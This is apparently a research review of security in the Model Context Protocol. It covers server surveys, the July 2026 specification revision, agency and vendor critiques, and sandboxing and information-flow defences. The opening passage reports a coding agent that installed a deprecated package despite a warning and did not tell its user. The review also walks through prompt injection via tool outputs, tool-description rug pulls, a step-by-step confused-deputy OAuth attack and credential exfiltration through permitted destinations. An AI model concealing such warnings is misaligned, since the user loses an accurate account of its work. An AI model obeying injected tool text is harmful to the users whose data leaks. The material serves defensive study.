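A warning on the package may not be enough. In one session the agent looked the package up on npm, received a message that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Glow Labs saw the same behaviour in products and models from several companies. The makers of coding agents could block deprecated servers, but each would have to do so separately. Only a patch from the package's owners would protect everyone who kept using it. Unrelated deployments also share the models' training data, so developers who have never read the same tutorial can receive the same outdated recommendation.

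### Scans of the public internet

Internet scans examine running services rather than the listings and code covered by registry surveys. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 40.6% offered their tools without requiring a login, 29.0% required a fixed token or key, and 30.5% used OAuth, the standard for delegated logins.

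Padilla ran four scans in July 2026, confirmed 640 live servers and tested 414 of them. The paper reports that 91.8% lacked OAuth. That figure includes servers that require a secret key instead, so it isn't the share with no login at all, though Padilla mistakes it for that in one passage. Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credentials in only one scan, and found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

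The two surveys disagree even on the same measure, since only 69.6% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed lacked OAuth. The way Padilla selected servers for testing probably explains much of the gap. The tests left out servers that rejected the scanner's first requests, and Padilla reports testing only servers that didn't require authentication, so the calculation would have excluded many servers that properly required a login.

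Some open servers don't need a password, such as one that provides a public railway timetable. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one gave access to a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

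Servers that use OAuth can be insecure too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common kind, present in 96.6% of the servers, involved a feature that lets an AI application register itself automatically with a login service. But the 119 came from 2,428 servers with OAuth, and the researchers considered only those that advertised automatic registration. They also had to exclude 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those servers may well have been among the safer ones.

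Padilla's manual checks confirmed 68 vulnerabilities, including SSRF flaws and a server that let outsiders alter its database queries. One server can have several vulnerabilities, so this count doesn't show what share of the 414 servers were vulnerable. Padilla also counted 687 tools that offered to run commands on the server's computer without any access control. That count is based largely on the tools' names, descriptions and inputs, so it doesn't establish what an attacker could do with each tool.

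Many of these servers are short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. The official registry had far less turnover, with only 133 entries (0.7%) missing at the end of Bharti's 89-day study period. Many internet-facing servers may never appear in the registry, and an entry can remain after its server has gone offline.

### Why the headline rates differ

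In November 2026, He, Patel and Wang (2026) released a dataset of CVE records about MCP in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*. They began with 119 records that mentioned MCP's full name or its initials, but many concerned unrelated technology such as computer chips or Linux drivers. After they removed these, along with duplicates and incomplete records, 24 remained, and 21 of those (87.5%) were rated critical or high severity.

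This doesn't mean that most flaws in MCP software are serious, let alone that most servers have a serious flaw. Researchers have more reason to look for and report severe flaws. The set ends in February 2026, before OX Security's reports on products that used the SDKs unsafely, and it excludes flaws without CVE numbers, such as the four in the abandoned servers. Fourteen records are dated January 2025, many of them only because the source gave no month and He and colleagues entered the first of January.

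| Survey | What it examined | Headline rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers in the official registry | about 7.6% | Servers with a high-severity weakness, after correction |
| Li and Gao | Code of servers listed in four other registries | 1.2% to 4.4%, depending on the registry | Servers with vulnerable code |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.6% | Servers whose tools anyone can use |
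| Zhou and colleagues | 119 live servers with OAuth | 100% | Servers with at least one flaw in the login process |
| Padilla | 414 live remote servers | 91.8% | Servers without OAuth |
| He and colleagues | 24 CVE records | 87.5% | Records rated critical or high |

Even within one study, the rate of vulnerable servers depends on the set of listings used. Li and Gao found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 listings, or 1.2%. But they scanned code from only four of the six registries, where they could extract tools from about 31,000 listings. The rate among those listings is 2.7%. Some servers appear in more than one registry, so the total can include the same flaw more than once.

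The rate a survey reports depends on its standard of proof as much as on its denominator. Li and Gao checked 41 flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37 (90% precision), while Kraishan confirmed only 7 of 42 findings of command injection. Both studies used pattern rules, but Li and Gao accepted a finding if a tool's input reached a dangerous operation without a check, whereas Kraishan counted every undecidable case as a false alarm. Kraishan points out that differences between published rates may reflect how each scanner was calibrated as much as real differences between servers.

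Surveys can differ widely even on a single flaw. Kraishan's corrected rate for SSRF is 0.95%, while BlueRock Security's rate for a similar exposure is 36.7%. Kraishan's scanner looked for only three patterns, so it may have missed many cases, and BlueRock may have counted servers that an attacker could not exploit. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of MCP servers that are vulnerable, though repeating either scan a year later could help track change.

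These rates don't measure harm. A flaw causes harm only if people use the server, an attacker can reach it, and there is something worth taking. The surveys also count each server once, however many users it has, even though ten packages account for most measured installs. A serious flaw in one of those ten could expose many people but would hardly change a rate calculated over 14,353 servers.

A scan for weaknesses can also miss an attack in progress. The harmful line in postmark-mcp, for example, matches none of the eight kinds of weakness that Kraishan's scanner checked for.

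Estimating harm would take different evidence, such as records of break-ins that companies had investigated, stolen keys that someone had used, or money lost. The open customer database is the closest any of these surveys comes to such evidence, but Zhou and colleagues established only that strangers could read its records. It is unknown whether anyone else had read them.

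## The July 2026 revision of MCP and official security guidance

On 28 July 2026 the maintainers released a revision of the MCP specification that changed how clients and servers connect, log in and keep track of unfinished work. It is the clearest case so far of a fix to the specification that all MCP deployments share. The revision removed some risks from the protocol, but it left logins optional, and its main changes take effect only where both the client and the server have adopted it.

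### How logins entered the standard

By 26 March 2025 the specification had a chapter on authorization, the rules that decide what a caller may do (the code project *Model Context Protocol in OCaml* includes a copy). The June 2025 text, Model Context Protocol (2025), made authorization optional. It recommended the rules for remote servers that had logins and called for local servers to take their credentials from the computer they ran on.

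The rules use OAuth, which lets a person give one program limited access to an account at another company without sharing the password. A login service asks the person for consent and sends the program a short-lived code through the person's browser. The program exchanges the code for a token, a string that works as a temporary pass. In MCP, the client sends the token with every request and the server checks it.

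Some servers have to handle two logins. Take an invented booking server that adds train journeys to people's calendars. AI applications log in to the booking server, which in turn logs in to a calendar company on each user's behalf. The calendar company knows the booking server by one fixed identity, whichever application the request began with. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker could exploit this arrangement:

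1. A traveller connects an assistant to the booking server and lets it use the calendar. The calendar company leaves a cookie in the traveller's browser to record the approval.
2. The attacker registers an application of their own with the booking server, which accepts any application automatically, and gives an address they control for the reply.
3. The traveller clicks a link from the attacker. The calendar company finds the cookie, assumes that the traveller has already agreed and skips the consent screen.
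4. The booking server receives the calendar company's code, creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can now use the calendar as the traveller.

Security engineers call the booking server a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for the wrong person. The attacker steals no password, and the calendar company follows its own rules throughout. The attack requires the fixed identity, the automatic registration and the remembered approval. It also requires the booking server to skip a check it must make, which is to ask the traveller to approve each new application by name before it contacts the calendar company. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) had described the problem by June 2025.

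A booking server might avoid the second login through token passthrough, which means accepting a token that the calendar company issued and forwarding it. Someone who had stolen a calendar token elsewhere could then use the booking server to reach the calendar, and the calendar company's logs might record the wrong source. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids token passthrough. The client must name the server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for other recipients and obtain its own token for the calendar.

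The previous revision, from November 2025, already banned servers from passing a caller's credential on to another service, but Kraishan's census in August 2026 still found a few that did.

### What changed on 28 July

Under earlier revisions, a client began with a handshake, and a remote server could then issue a session identifier for the client to repeat in every later request. A company running a server on many machines had to send each client back to the same machine or keep a shared record of sessions. The maintainers' announcement of May 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), presented removing sessions mainly as a way to run MCP on ordinary web infrastructure. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any machine can answer it. The revision also recommends, but does not require, that the client identify itself.

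The change also had a security benefit, because an attacker who stole a session identifier might have been able to impersonate its user. But many services still have to remember something between requests, and their developers can reintroduce the same weakness in their own code. For example, a shop's server can create a basket and return its number, called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. If the shop numbers its baskets sequentially and never checks who owns them, one customer can guess another's basket number and change that customer's order.

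The official change list, Model Context Protocol (2026), contains several other changes that affect security.

| Change | Risk it reduces | Duty for developers |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol-level sessions | Theft of a session identifier | Check who owns each handle |
| Servers can question a user only while handling a request | Questions that arrive out of nowhere | Protect any unfinished work that the client holds in the meantime |
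| The requested operation and tool appear in the request's headers | None directly, but filtering becomes easier | Reject a request if its headers and body disagree |
| Clients check which login service sent a code | Handing the code to an attacker's login service | Login services have to name themselves for the check to work |
| Clients tie credentials to the login service that issued them | Use of credentials at the wrong service | Register again if a server changes its login service |
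| Metadata documents replace automatic registration | Applications that register under any name they like | Login services must safely fetch a document from a stranger's address |

The check on login services is meant to stop a mix-up attack. An AI application may use dozens of login services, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to trick the client into sending them a code that an honest service issued. If the honest service includes its name with the code, the client can detect the mismatch. But the maintainers only recommended that services include their names, and clients have to check the name only when it is present. In a future version, clients will be expected to reject codes that come without a name.

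Automatic registration was also a condition for the confused-deputy attack, and Zhou and colleagues had found flaws related to it in nearly all the OAuth servers they tested. Under the new method, an application identifies itself by the web address of a document about it. This shows who controls the address, but it also requires the login service to open an address that a stranger chose, which creates a risk of SSRF. The maintainers recommend that login services take this risk into account. The document also can't prove which program on a user's computer will receive the code, so another program there could pose as a well-known application.

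The maintainers deprecated sampling, which lets a server request text from the user's model, and roots, which lets a client list the folders a server should work in. Developers who give up sampling will need their own account with a model provider, which gives them another key to protect. The security company Backslash listed the end of roots among three sources of new attacks (Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*). Losing roots probably does little harm, because a local server could usually open folders outside the list anyway.

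Deprecated features get at least twelve months' notice before removal, and the maintainers must approve each removal separately. The maintainers also created a formal system of optional extensions, so a host can leave out new features it doesn't want, such as interfaces supplied by servers. The longer notice and the extensions should make later revisions easier to adopt, though the notice also keeps features in use after the maintainers have decided against them.

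### What is mandatory and what is only recommended

News reports often blurred the difference between what the specification requires ("must") and what it only recommends ("should"). SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) said that the revision "mandates OAuth 2.1", but the change list doesn't make logins compulsory. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which contains the new rules for remote connections, only recommends that servers authenticate their callers. A server that lets anyone use its tools can therefore comply with the specification, and the open servers that Zhou and colleagues found could too.

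A server that offers logins must follow much stricter rules, though many of them are older than the revision. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol already required clients to use PKCE, which checks that the program redeeming an authorization code is the one that started the login. The security company Akamai nevertheless credited the July 2026 revision with making PKCE compulsory.

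The twelve-month deprecation window applies to particular features, such as sampling. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) mistakenly described it as a window for "legacy versions" and said companies had that long to get ready. The maintainers removed sessions from the new revision immediately, but software that uses an older revision can keep using sessions as long as both sides support them.

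Under the separate guide to best practices, clients must not open a login address through a command-line program and must reject addresses of dangerous types, which would have prevented the mcp-remote flaw. An application that offers one-click installation of a local server must show the user the whole command and get approval, but is only advised to run the server in a sandbox. On the dispute with OX Security, the guide maintains that the local transport is "not inherently vulnerable".

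Optional rules can cause problems even when every developer means well. *Compatibility at a Cost* (March 2026), a study of the SDKs, argues that MCP made many constraints optional so that it could work with varied agents, and that this made the SDKs easy to misuse. The possible results it lists include prompt injection that the user never notices. The maintainers have since begun requiring a matching test in the suite they use to grade official SDKs before a proposed change to the standard can become final. This helps keep the SDKs consistent, but nobody has to run the tests on the thousands of servers built with them.

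### Akamai's warnings

In Akamai's analysis, *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri agreed that the revision removed old risks but argued that it moved important security work from the protocol to developers. Akamai published the analysis on 25 June 2026, before the final text came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026). The maintainers do not seem to have replied directly, though parts of the final text deal with the same problems.

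The first warning was about tasks that pause for user input. When a server needs an answer from the user partway through a task, it now sends the client a question and a record of the task so far, instead of keeping a connection open. The client returns the record with the answer, and a malicious client could alter the record before returning it. In an example from the maintainers' May announcement, a server asks a user to confirm the deletion of three files, and the record is an encoded but readable list of those files. A server that accepted an altered list without checking it could delete files that nobody had approved.

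The corresponding example in the final text, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), has a placeholder for an encrypted record that would reveal tampering. Servers must treat a returned record as if an attacker had written it. If changing the record could affect what the caller is allowed to do, servers must also protect it against alteration, for instance with a tag computed from a secret key. Zavodchik and colleagues acknowledged that the draft told developers to check the record, but objected that it set no standard method. The final text suggests two kinds of protection and lets the developer choose. In August the Agentic AI Foundation published a guide to the subject, Körbächer's *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026).

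Protecting a record against alteration doesn't stop a client from sending it more than once. If a record approves one $50 refund and expires after ten minutes, a client could submit it repeatedly in that time and collect $50 each time, unless the server notes that it has already paid. The specification therefore requires servers to enforce single use themselves where it matters. To do that, all of a company's machines need to share a list of used records, and the revision was supposed to make that kind of sharing unnecessary.

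Akamai's second warning concerned gateways, which are programs that filter traffic on its way to a server. Suppose a company's gateway blocks a tool that deletes bookings, but reads only the headers of each request. An attacker could name a harmless search tool in the headers and ask for the deletion in the body. Servers must reject requests whose headers and body don't match in this way, a rule that the May announcement had already described but Akamai's discussion omits. The danger therefore comes from servers that don't follow the rule.

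Headers can also expose secrets. A server's developer can mark some of a tool's inputs for copying into the headers, and clients must then copy them. If the developer marks an access key by mistake, compliant clients will expose it to every gateway and logging system on the way.

The third warning was about MCP Apps, the extension that lets a server supply forms, dashboards and other interactive panels. An attacker who can store harmful code in a server's content could make it run when another user opens the panel. The host has to display panels in a sandbox, which should protect the rest of the application, but a panel could still show a convincing request for a password or send out the data it displays. The maintainers designed the extension so that hosts can review a panel's template in advance and any tool call from a panel goes through the same consent process as other calls, but neither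 measure prevents a user from typing a password into a false form.

Akamai also warned that a client can put false information in the details it now attaches to each request, such as a claim to be an administrator, and that a server might accept it without checking. Clients already described themselves in the old handshake, so the risk isn't entirely new. Akamai's other concern was that an attacker could start many long, resource-intensive tasks and disconnect, leaving the server to finish them. Limits on what each user may run would help with this, but developers have to set them.

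Akamai is right that much now depends on developers, but it overstates how much the old protocol did for them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) pointed out in May that MCP had never required a session to belong to an identified user, so developers already had to link sessions to users themselves before the revision. Akamai sells products that filter this traffic, so it gains if companies think the new risks are large.

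Some developers can now offer protection they couldn't before. Supabase, a database company, ran its MCP server without sessions, which made it hard to ask users anything during a task. It plans to use the new method to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data.

### How quickly the ecosystem adopted it

The maintainers locked the text on 21 May and gave developers ten weeks to test it, with trial versions of the main SDKs. On release day, the MCP project announced that the official TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the new revision, with Rust support in beta. Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents and Amazon's service for hosting them also supported it that day. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support in Claude as still rolling out.

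This is fast for a change that breaks existing software, but it mostly shows that new tools were available, not that people had started using them. Kale (2026) wrote in a September article, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, that Cloudflare's customers Sentry and Linear had adopted the revision right away, but Cloudflare said in the release announcement only that they could do so.

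No one has published a figure for the share of clients or servers that use the new revision. SDK downloads don't measure this, because an application can install a new library and still connect to old servers. Every request under the new revision includes its protocol version, so a large host or gateway could easily count how many of its connections use it. Publishing these counts regularly would show how long a fix to the specification takes to reach the people it is meant to protect.

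Support for older revisions preserves some of the old risks. A client that supports both old and new revisions may try the new one first and fall back to the old handshake if the server doesn't appear to support it. Such a client still needs its old code for sessions and for server requests that can arrive at any time. A malicious server could gain access to those features by responding as if it supported only an older revision.

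Gateways have a similar problem, because the older revisions don't require servers to compare headers with bodies. The specification recommends that gateways that enforce header-based rules reject requests that use an old version or don't specify one. Following this advice makes a company safer but cuts off customers who haven't updated, so many companies will probably accept the old requests for a while.

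Old features can last a long time. The maintainers first deprecated an early method of connecting to remote servers in March 2025, then gave it another year's notice in July 2026. It may remain in use until at least July 2027, which is 28 months after the first warning. Automatic registration also still works, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the confused-deputy attack still applies to some servers.

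### The NSA's criticisms

The NSA released *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) on 20 May, one day before the maintainers locked the new text, so the report describes the protocol as it stood before the revision. Its main complaint is that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model", and that safety depends more on careful developers than on the protocol's guarantees. The revision dealt with some of the agency's specific criticisms.

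| The NSA's criticism | What the July revision did |
|---|---|
| Sessions need not belong to an identified user | Removed sessions; official guidance recommends tying handles to users |
| Many servers have no login | Left logins optional |
| A trusted server can change what it does without new approval | Added no rule on new approval |
| Messages carry no proof that nobody has altered them | Required such protection only for some records held by clients |
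| Developers decide for themselves what to log | Set common labels for tracing a request between systems, but did not require audit logs |

The third criticism matters most for the attacks on agents described earlier because it covers rug pulls. The NSA cites an Invariant Labs demonstration with WhatsApp, in which a malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The new description made the agent take the user's messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. An agent that used only the new revision would still be open to this attack.

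The report is less reliable on some details. It introduces its cases as risks "identified and/or exploited" in the real world, but it names no victims, and several of the cases are researchers' demonstrations. It says broad permissions let malicious or compromised tools copy private GitHub data into public view, but in the Invariant Labs test it cites, the tools were genuine and the hostile text came from a bug report.

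The NSA also states that the core specification has no requirements for managing tokens over time. The November 2025 revision, which its report cites, did require login services to regularly replace some long-lasting tokens. But that rule applied only to servers that had logins, so the agency's wider point about optional security holds.

Most of the NSA's recommendations are for organisations that use MCP. It advises them to choose servers that are still maintained, keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data, and run each tool with as few permissions as possible. It also advises them to filter outgoing connections, check the output of one tool before another uses it, record every call, and search their own networks for unauthorised servers. An organisation can do most of this with ordinary security software, without waiting for the protocol's maintainers. But each organisation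 has to do the work itself, and small companies may not have anyone who can.

The NSA prefers local servers for private data because less of it then leaves the organisation. But a malicious local server can read whatever its user can, so this advice is safe only if each tool is also isolated, as the agency recommends. The NSA also wants sensitive messages to carry signatures and expiry times. A company that runs both the client and the server could add these, but an outside client wouldn't know how to check them unless the two companies had agreed on a format. A common format in the specification would make such separate agreements unnecessary.

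For guidance on agents in general, the NSA refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency. It also cites work on MCP by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within the standards body OASIS. That work raised similar concerns about permissions and trust between components.

The coalition's advice soon needed revision too. After the maintainers released the new text for testing, the contributor imolloy listed the parts of the coalition's white paper to review, beginning with its advice on sessions. Organisations that rely on guidance written before July 2026 have to check it too, because advice on protecting session identifiers does not help protect the handles that have replaced them.

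## Designs that limit the damage

The NSA advises organisations to isolate each tool and give it few permissions in case one becomes malicious. Signed tool definitions and frozen dependencies make this less likely, but they don't help once users install harmful code released by a trusted publisher or by someone who has taken over the publisher's account. Several research groups have built systems that limit what a malicious server can access. Some did very well in their developers' tests, but each covers only part of the problem, and the strictest also prevent agents from finishing ordinary work.

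### One malicious email server

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that uses three local MCP servers, one each for the shop's private code repository, mailbox and database of 40,000 customers. An update makes the email server malicious. The server's code can act directly on the computer, and the text it returns can influence the model, which can call the other two servers.

| Arrangement | What the email server's code can reach | What it can reach by misleading the model |
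|---|---|---|
| All three servers share one machine account | The mailbox, the user's files and the other servers' keys, and so the repository and database | Anything the agent's tools can do |
| Each server has its own sandbox | The mailbox | Anything the agent's tools can do |
| Each server also has a narrow, short-lived credential | The part of the mailbox its credential covers | The parts of the repository and database that the other credentials cover |
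| Rules also govern data flow between tools | The same part of the mailbox, and any data the agent may send by email | Only data that the rules allow into an email |

With a shared account, the attacker may not need the model. The email server can open the settings file that holds the other servers' keys and use those keys to query the customer database directly. Approval prompts don't prevent this because, as *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out, approving a tool call doesn't limit which files the program behind the tool can open.

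### A sandbox for each server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that gives each MCP server a manifest listing what the server may use, much as an Android app declares that it needs the camera. A second component runs the server in a container and blocks access to anything not on the list. The manifest for the shop's email server would list its own access key and a connection to the email company, but none of the user's other files.

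Bühler and colleagues first tested a server they wrote to steal an SSH key. It succeeded without a sandbox. When they blocked only its network access, it could read the key but not send it. After they also restricted its file access, it couldn't read the key. They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped all nine attacks that tried to exceed a server's permissions, but could not stop attacks that stayed within them. In one of these, a clock server's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server.

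The protection slows servers only slightly, adding a few hundred milliseconds at startup and an average of less than a millisecond to each later operation. Writing accurate manifests is harder, so Bühler and colleagues had a language model draft them from each server's code. They report that developers found 80.9% of the drafts correct, but most of the 96 developers they asked never replied, so the figure is based on about 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable. In a separate check of 48 servers, 28 drafts exactly matched a manifest written by a person. Most errors were missing permissions, which could break a server but would not expose anything.

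*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a similar container and adds that the container should inherit no credentials from the computer. For the online shop, this would keep the email server's code from reaching the repository and the database.

### When the model carries the data

The sandboxes don't separate the three servers completely, because the same model reads from all of them. Suppose the email server is malicious and returns a fake customer message with hidden instructions to look up other customers' addresses and include them in the reply. If the model follows these instructions, it gets the addresses from the database server and passes them to the email server, even though each program uses only its own permissions.

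Models also move secrets between servers when nobody is attacking. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary tasks with eight trustworthy servers, including ones for files, databases, code and web browsing. They planted fake credentials in the data and checked whether the models copied them across a boundary. Some tasks asked for an exact copy, so the main measure covers only tasks that the models could finish without copying the credentials, such as writing a summary. The models copied them in 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs. The study didn't test email, which would be a worse destination than most of those it tested because the data would leave the company.

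Instructions to be careful help some models much more than others. Detailed instructions with examples reduced the rate at which GPT-5.4 copied credentials on these tasks from 13.9% to 0.3%. With the same instructions, MiniMax-M2.7 still copied credentials in 26.9% of all its risky tasks, down from 50.9%. Li and colleagues also tried a program that intercepted attempts to write a credential the agent had read. In 39 paired runs on the riskiest kind of task, the share of runs that leaked fell from 79.5% to 51.3%.

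Cutting off an agent's network access completely is effective, but it also blocks some legitimate work. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent in a sandbox with no network access. None of the attacks caused harm, but the agent finished only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks required it to upload a report. Once a program outside the sandbox began delivering requests addressed to an approved service, the uploads worked again, but injected instructions could add a secret to one of them.

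Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". They added a check that blocked any request containing a complete line from a sensitive file. This restored all the harmless work but missed two attacks that sent only the secret value from such a line. Their study is small and uses one model, but the problem doesn't depend on the model, because a rule that restricts only where data can go can't protect data sent to a permitted destination.

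Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured the same trade-off in MCP with three levels of isolation between servers.

| Isolation between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The tests used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, so current models would probably resist more of the attacks. The loss of usefulness may have changed less, since even with a more capable model, an assistant that can't move data between servers can't put an order's status in an email. Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension to MCP, AttestMCP, with user approval as its default. A simple warning to the model left 47.2% of attacks successful. They compare this with the 8.7% from AttestMCP's strictest setting, but the 31.7% from its default setting is the fairer comparison.

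### Narrow credentials

The shop can also limit the damage by restricting what each server's key allows. The assistant handles one customer at a time, so the database could issue a key that reads only that customer's orders and expires after ten minutes. A misled model could then expose the records of one customer instead of 40,000. The repository key could be read-only and cover only the public help pages. Gaire and colleagues recommend short-lived keys with narrow permissions for each tool.

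While the malicious server is still running, limiting what each key can access matters more than making keys expire quickly, because the agent keeps giving the server new ones. Quick expiry becomes important once the shop removes the server, because any copied keys soon stop working, unlike the long-lasting keys at Smithery.

A tool can use a key with limited permissions only if the service behind it offers one, and MCP servers can undo the protection such a key gives. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that many of these servers check authorization once and then store the credential, and that fewer check again when a different agent calls. The July 2026 authorization rules prevent a token for one server from working at another, but they don't specify how much each token should allow.

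When a service offers only keys with broad permissions, software between the model and the tools can apply narrower rules to each call. Progent, a research system, checks the tool's name and inputs against fixed rules. Singh and Srinivasa cite its results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while injected text tries to mislead them. With Progent, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

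Someone still has to choose suitable rules before the assistant starts work. That is easy when the task is to look up one customer's order status, but investigating why sales fell last month may require access to most of the database.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. As TechSpot describes it, CaMeL uses two language models. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program, but never reads the emails or documents the program will handle. A quarantined model reads them but can't use any tools. Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* as a break from two and a half years of little progress.

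Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks the assistant to answer the latest customer email with the status of that customer's order. The planning model might write this simplified program:

```python
mail = get_latest_email()
number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", mail)
order = look_up_order(number)
send_email(to=mail.sender, body=order.status)
```

If the email contains instructions to send out the whole customer list, they may fool the quarantined model, but the worst it can do is return a wrong order number. It can't add a line to the program, and the instructions never reach the planning model.

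A wrong order number could still reveal another customer's order, so CaMeL also tracks where data comes from and who may see it. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), each value's label lists the sources that influenced it and the components allowed to read it. The shop could allow only staff and the customer who placed an order to receive its status. Before sending the email, the interpreter that runs the program would check whether this rule permits the sender's address and, if not, block the message or ask the user.

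CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, according to Singh and Srinivasa. In exchange for the lower score, it comes with a proof that untrusted data cannot direct the program. As long as its assumptions hold, the proof covers attacks that the benchmark doesn't test, including new ones. It doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, because hostile text can still make the quarantined model return false information.

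The 77% may not carry over to other kinds of work. The planning model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that researchers had to add this information to every tool description in two benchmarks. The description of the railway timetable tool shown earlier, for instance, covers only its input. Long tasks are also harder to plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that plans for operating a computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the customer's email requests, no useful plan is possible until a model has read the email.

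CaMeL also relies on the tools themselves, which is a serious weakness if the email server is malicious. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL's published code with a tool that secretly stored a private email and repeated it in a later reply. CaMeL labelled the later reply as public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient, although it had blocked an attempt to send the same email directly. The test depended on the operator having declared that the tool had no side effects, which an operator who trusted the tool might well do.

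### Germline: limiting what a tool can remember

Aun and colleagues designed Germline, a system for MCP that assumes a server's code may be malicious even if its publisher has signed it. In their example, a tool sends scanned documents to an outside company that turns them into text. The tool handles a salary sheet in one call, secretly keeps a copy, and later adds that copy to an invoice it sends to the company. A sandbox allows the request because the company is an approved destination.

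Germline handles each tool call as follows:

1. It keeps a clean copy of the server running that has never received user data.
2. It checks which outside services the tool has declared and which data each may receive.
3. It makes temporary copies of the clean server and gives each only the data its destinations may see.
4. A separate program, the broker, delivers a request only if it comes from the copy meant for that destination.
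5. It deletes the temporary copies after the call.

The copy that contacts the text-recognition company has therefore never held the salary sheet, so its hidden code still runs but has nothing to steal. If a harmless tool needs to remember something between calls, the broker stores it separately for each level of access.

Aun and colleagues wrote 51 attack cases for servers that handled documents, databases, web pages, code and email. They ran each case three times and compared several levels of protection.

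| Protection | Runs that leaked data, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check only | 114 (74.5%) |
| Signature check and labels on tool replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline with all of a call's data in one copy | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full Germline | 0 |

The sandbox-style limits on files and destinations more than halved the leaks, but a third of the runs still leaked. Starting a new process for each call erased the tool's memory, but it could not stop the tool from mixing two documents within the same call. Germline uses separate copies to address this.

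Zero leaks is an impressive result, but Aun and colleagues wrote both the defence and the attacks. They also had a language model write 91 more malicious variants, and Germline stopped those too. Their mathematical proof is better evidence that Germline would stop attacks nobody has tried, but it assumes that the temporary copies can't communicate, and it doesn't cover secrets sent through the timing of requests.

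Germline reduced usefulness very little in these tests. The harmless tools completed all 99 steps, and an agent finished all seven tasks. In 780 calls, four official MCP servers returned the same results with Germline as without it, except for the current time. A typical call took 39 to 110 milliseconds with Germline instead of 1 to 18, a delay few users would notice while waiting for a language model.

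Most of the work would probably be labelling the data. The shop would have to record which documents are confidential and what each outside service may receive, and Germline would enforce any mistakes in those records. Germline also can't copy a server that runs on someone else's computers, so it treats each reply from one as if it might contain the most sensitive data that server is allowed to receive. In one test, this blocked three public posts by a harmless tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.

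Aun and colleagues leave ordinary prompt injection to systems such as CaMeL, so the shop would need both kinds of protection. Even with both, an attack by a server like postmark-mcp might succeed, because Germline doesn't cover harmful commands to permitted destinations.

### Secure MCP

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Secure MCP, which would build many of these controls into the protocol. A central registry would give every user, agent, server and data source a verified identity, and the two sides of each connection would check each other's identity. Every tool call would carry a record of who requested it, which agents passed it on, how risky it is and how sensitive its data is. A policy engine would allow the call, refuse it or allow it with conditions, such as hiding personal details, and a signed log would record the decision.

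For the online shop, the policy engine could block sensitive customer data from going into an email, but it relies on the agent to supply the sensitivity level when it builds the request. The agent may mislabel addresses that the model has read and rewritten as part of a message. CaMeL deals with this by tracking each value through a program.

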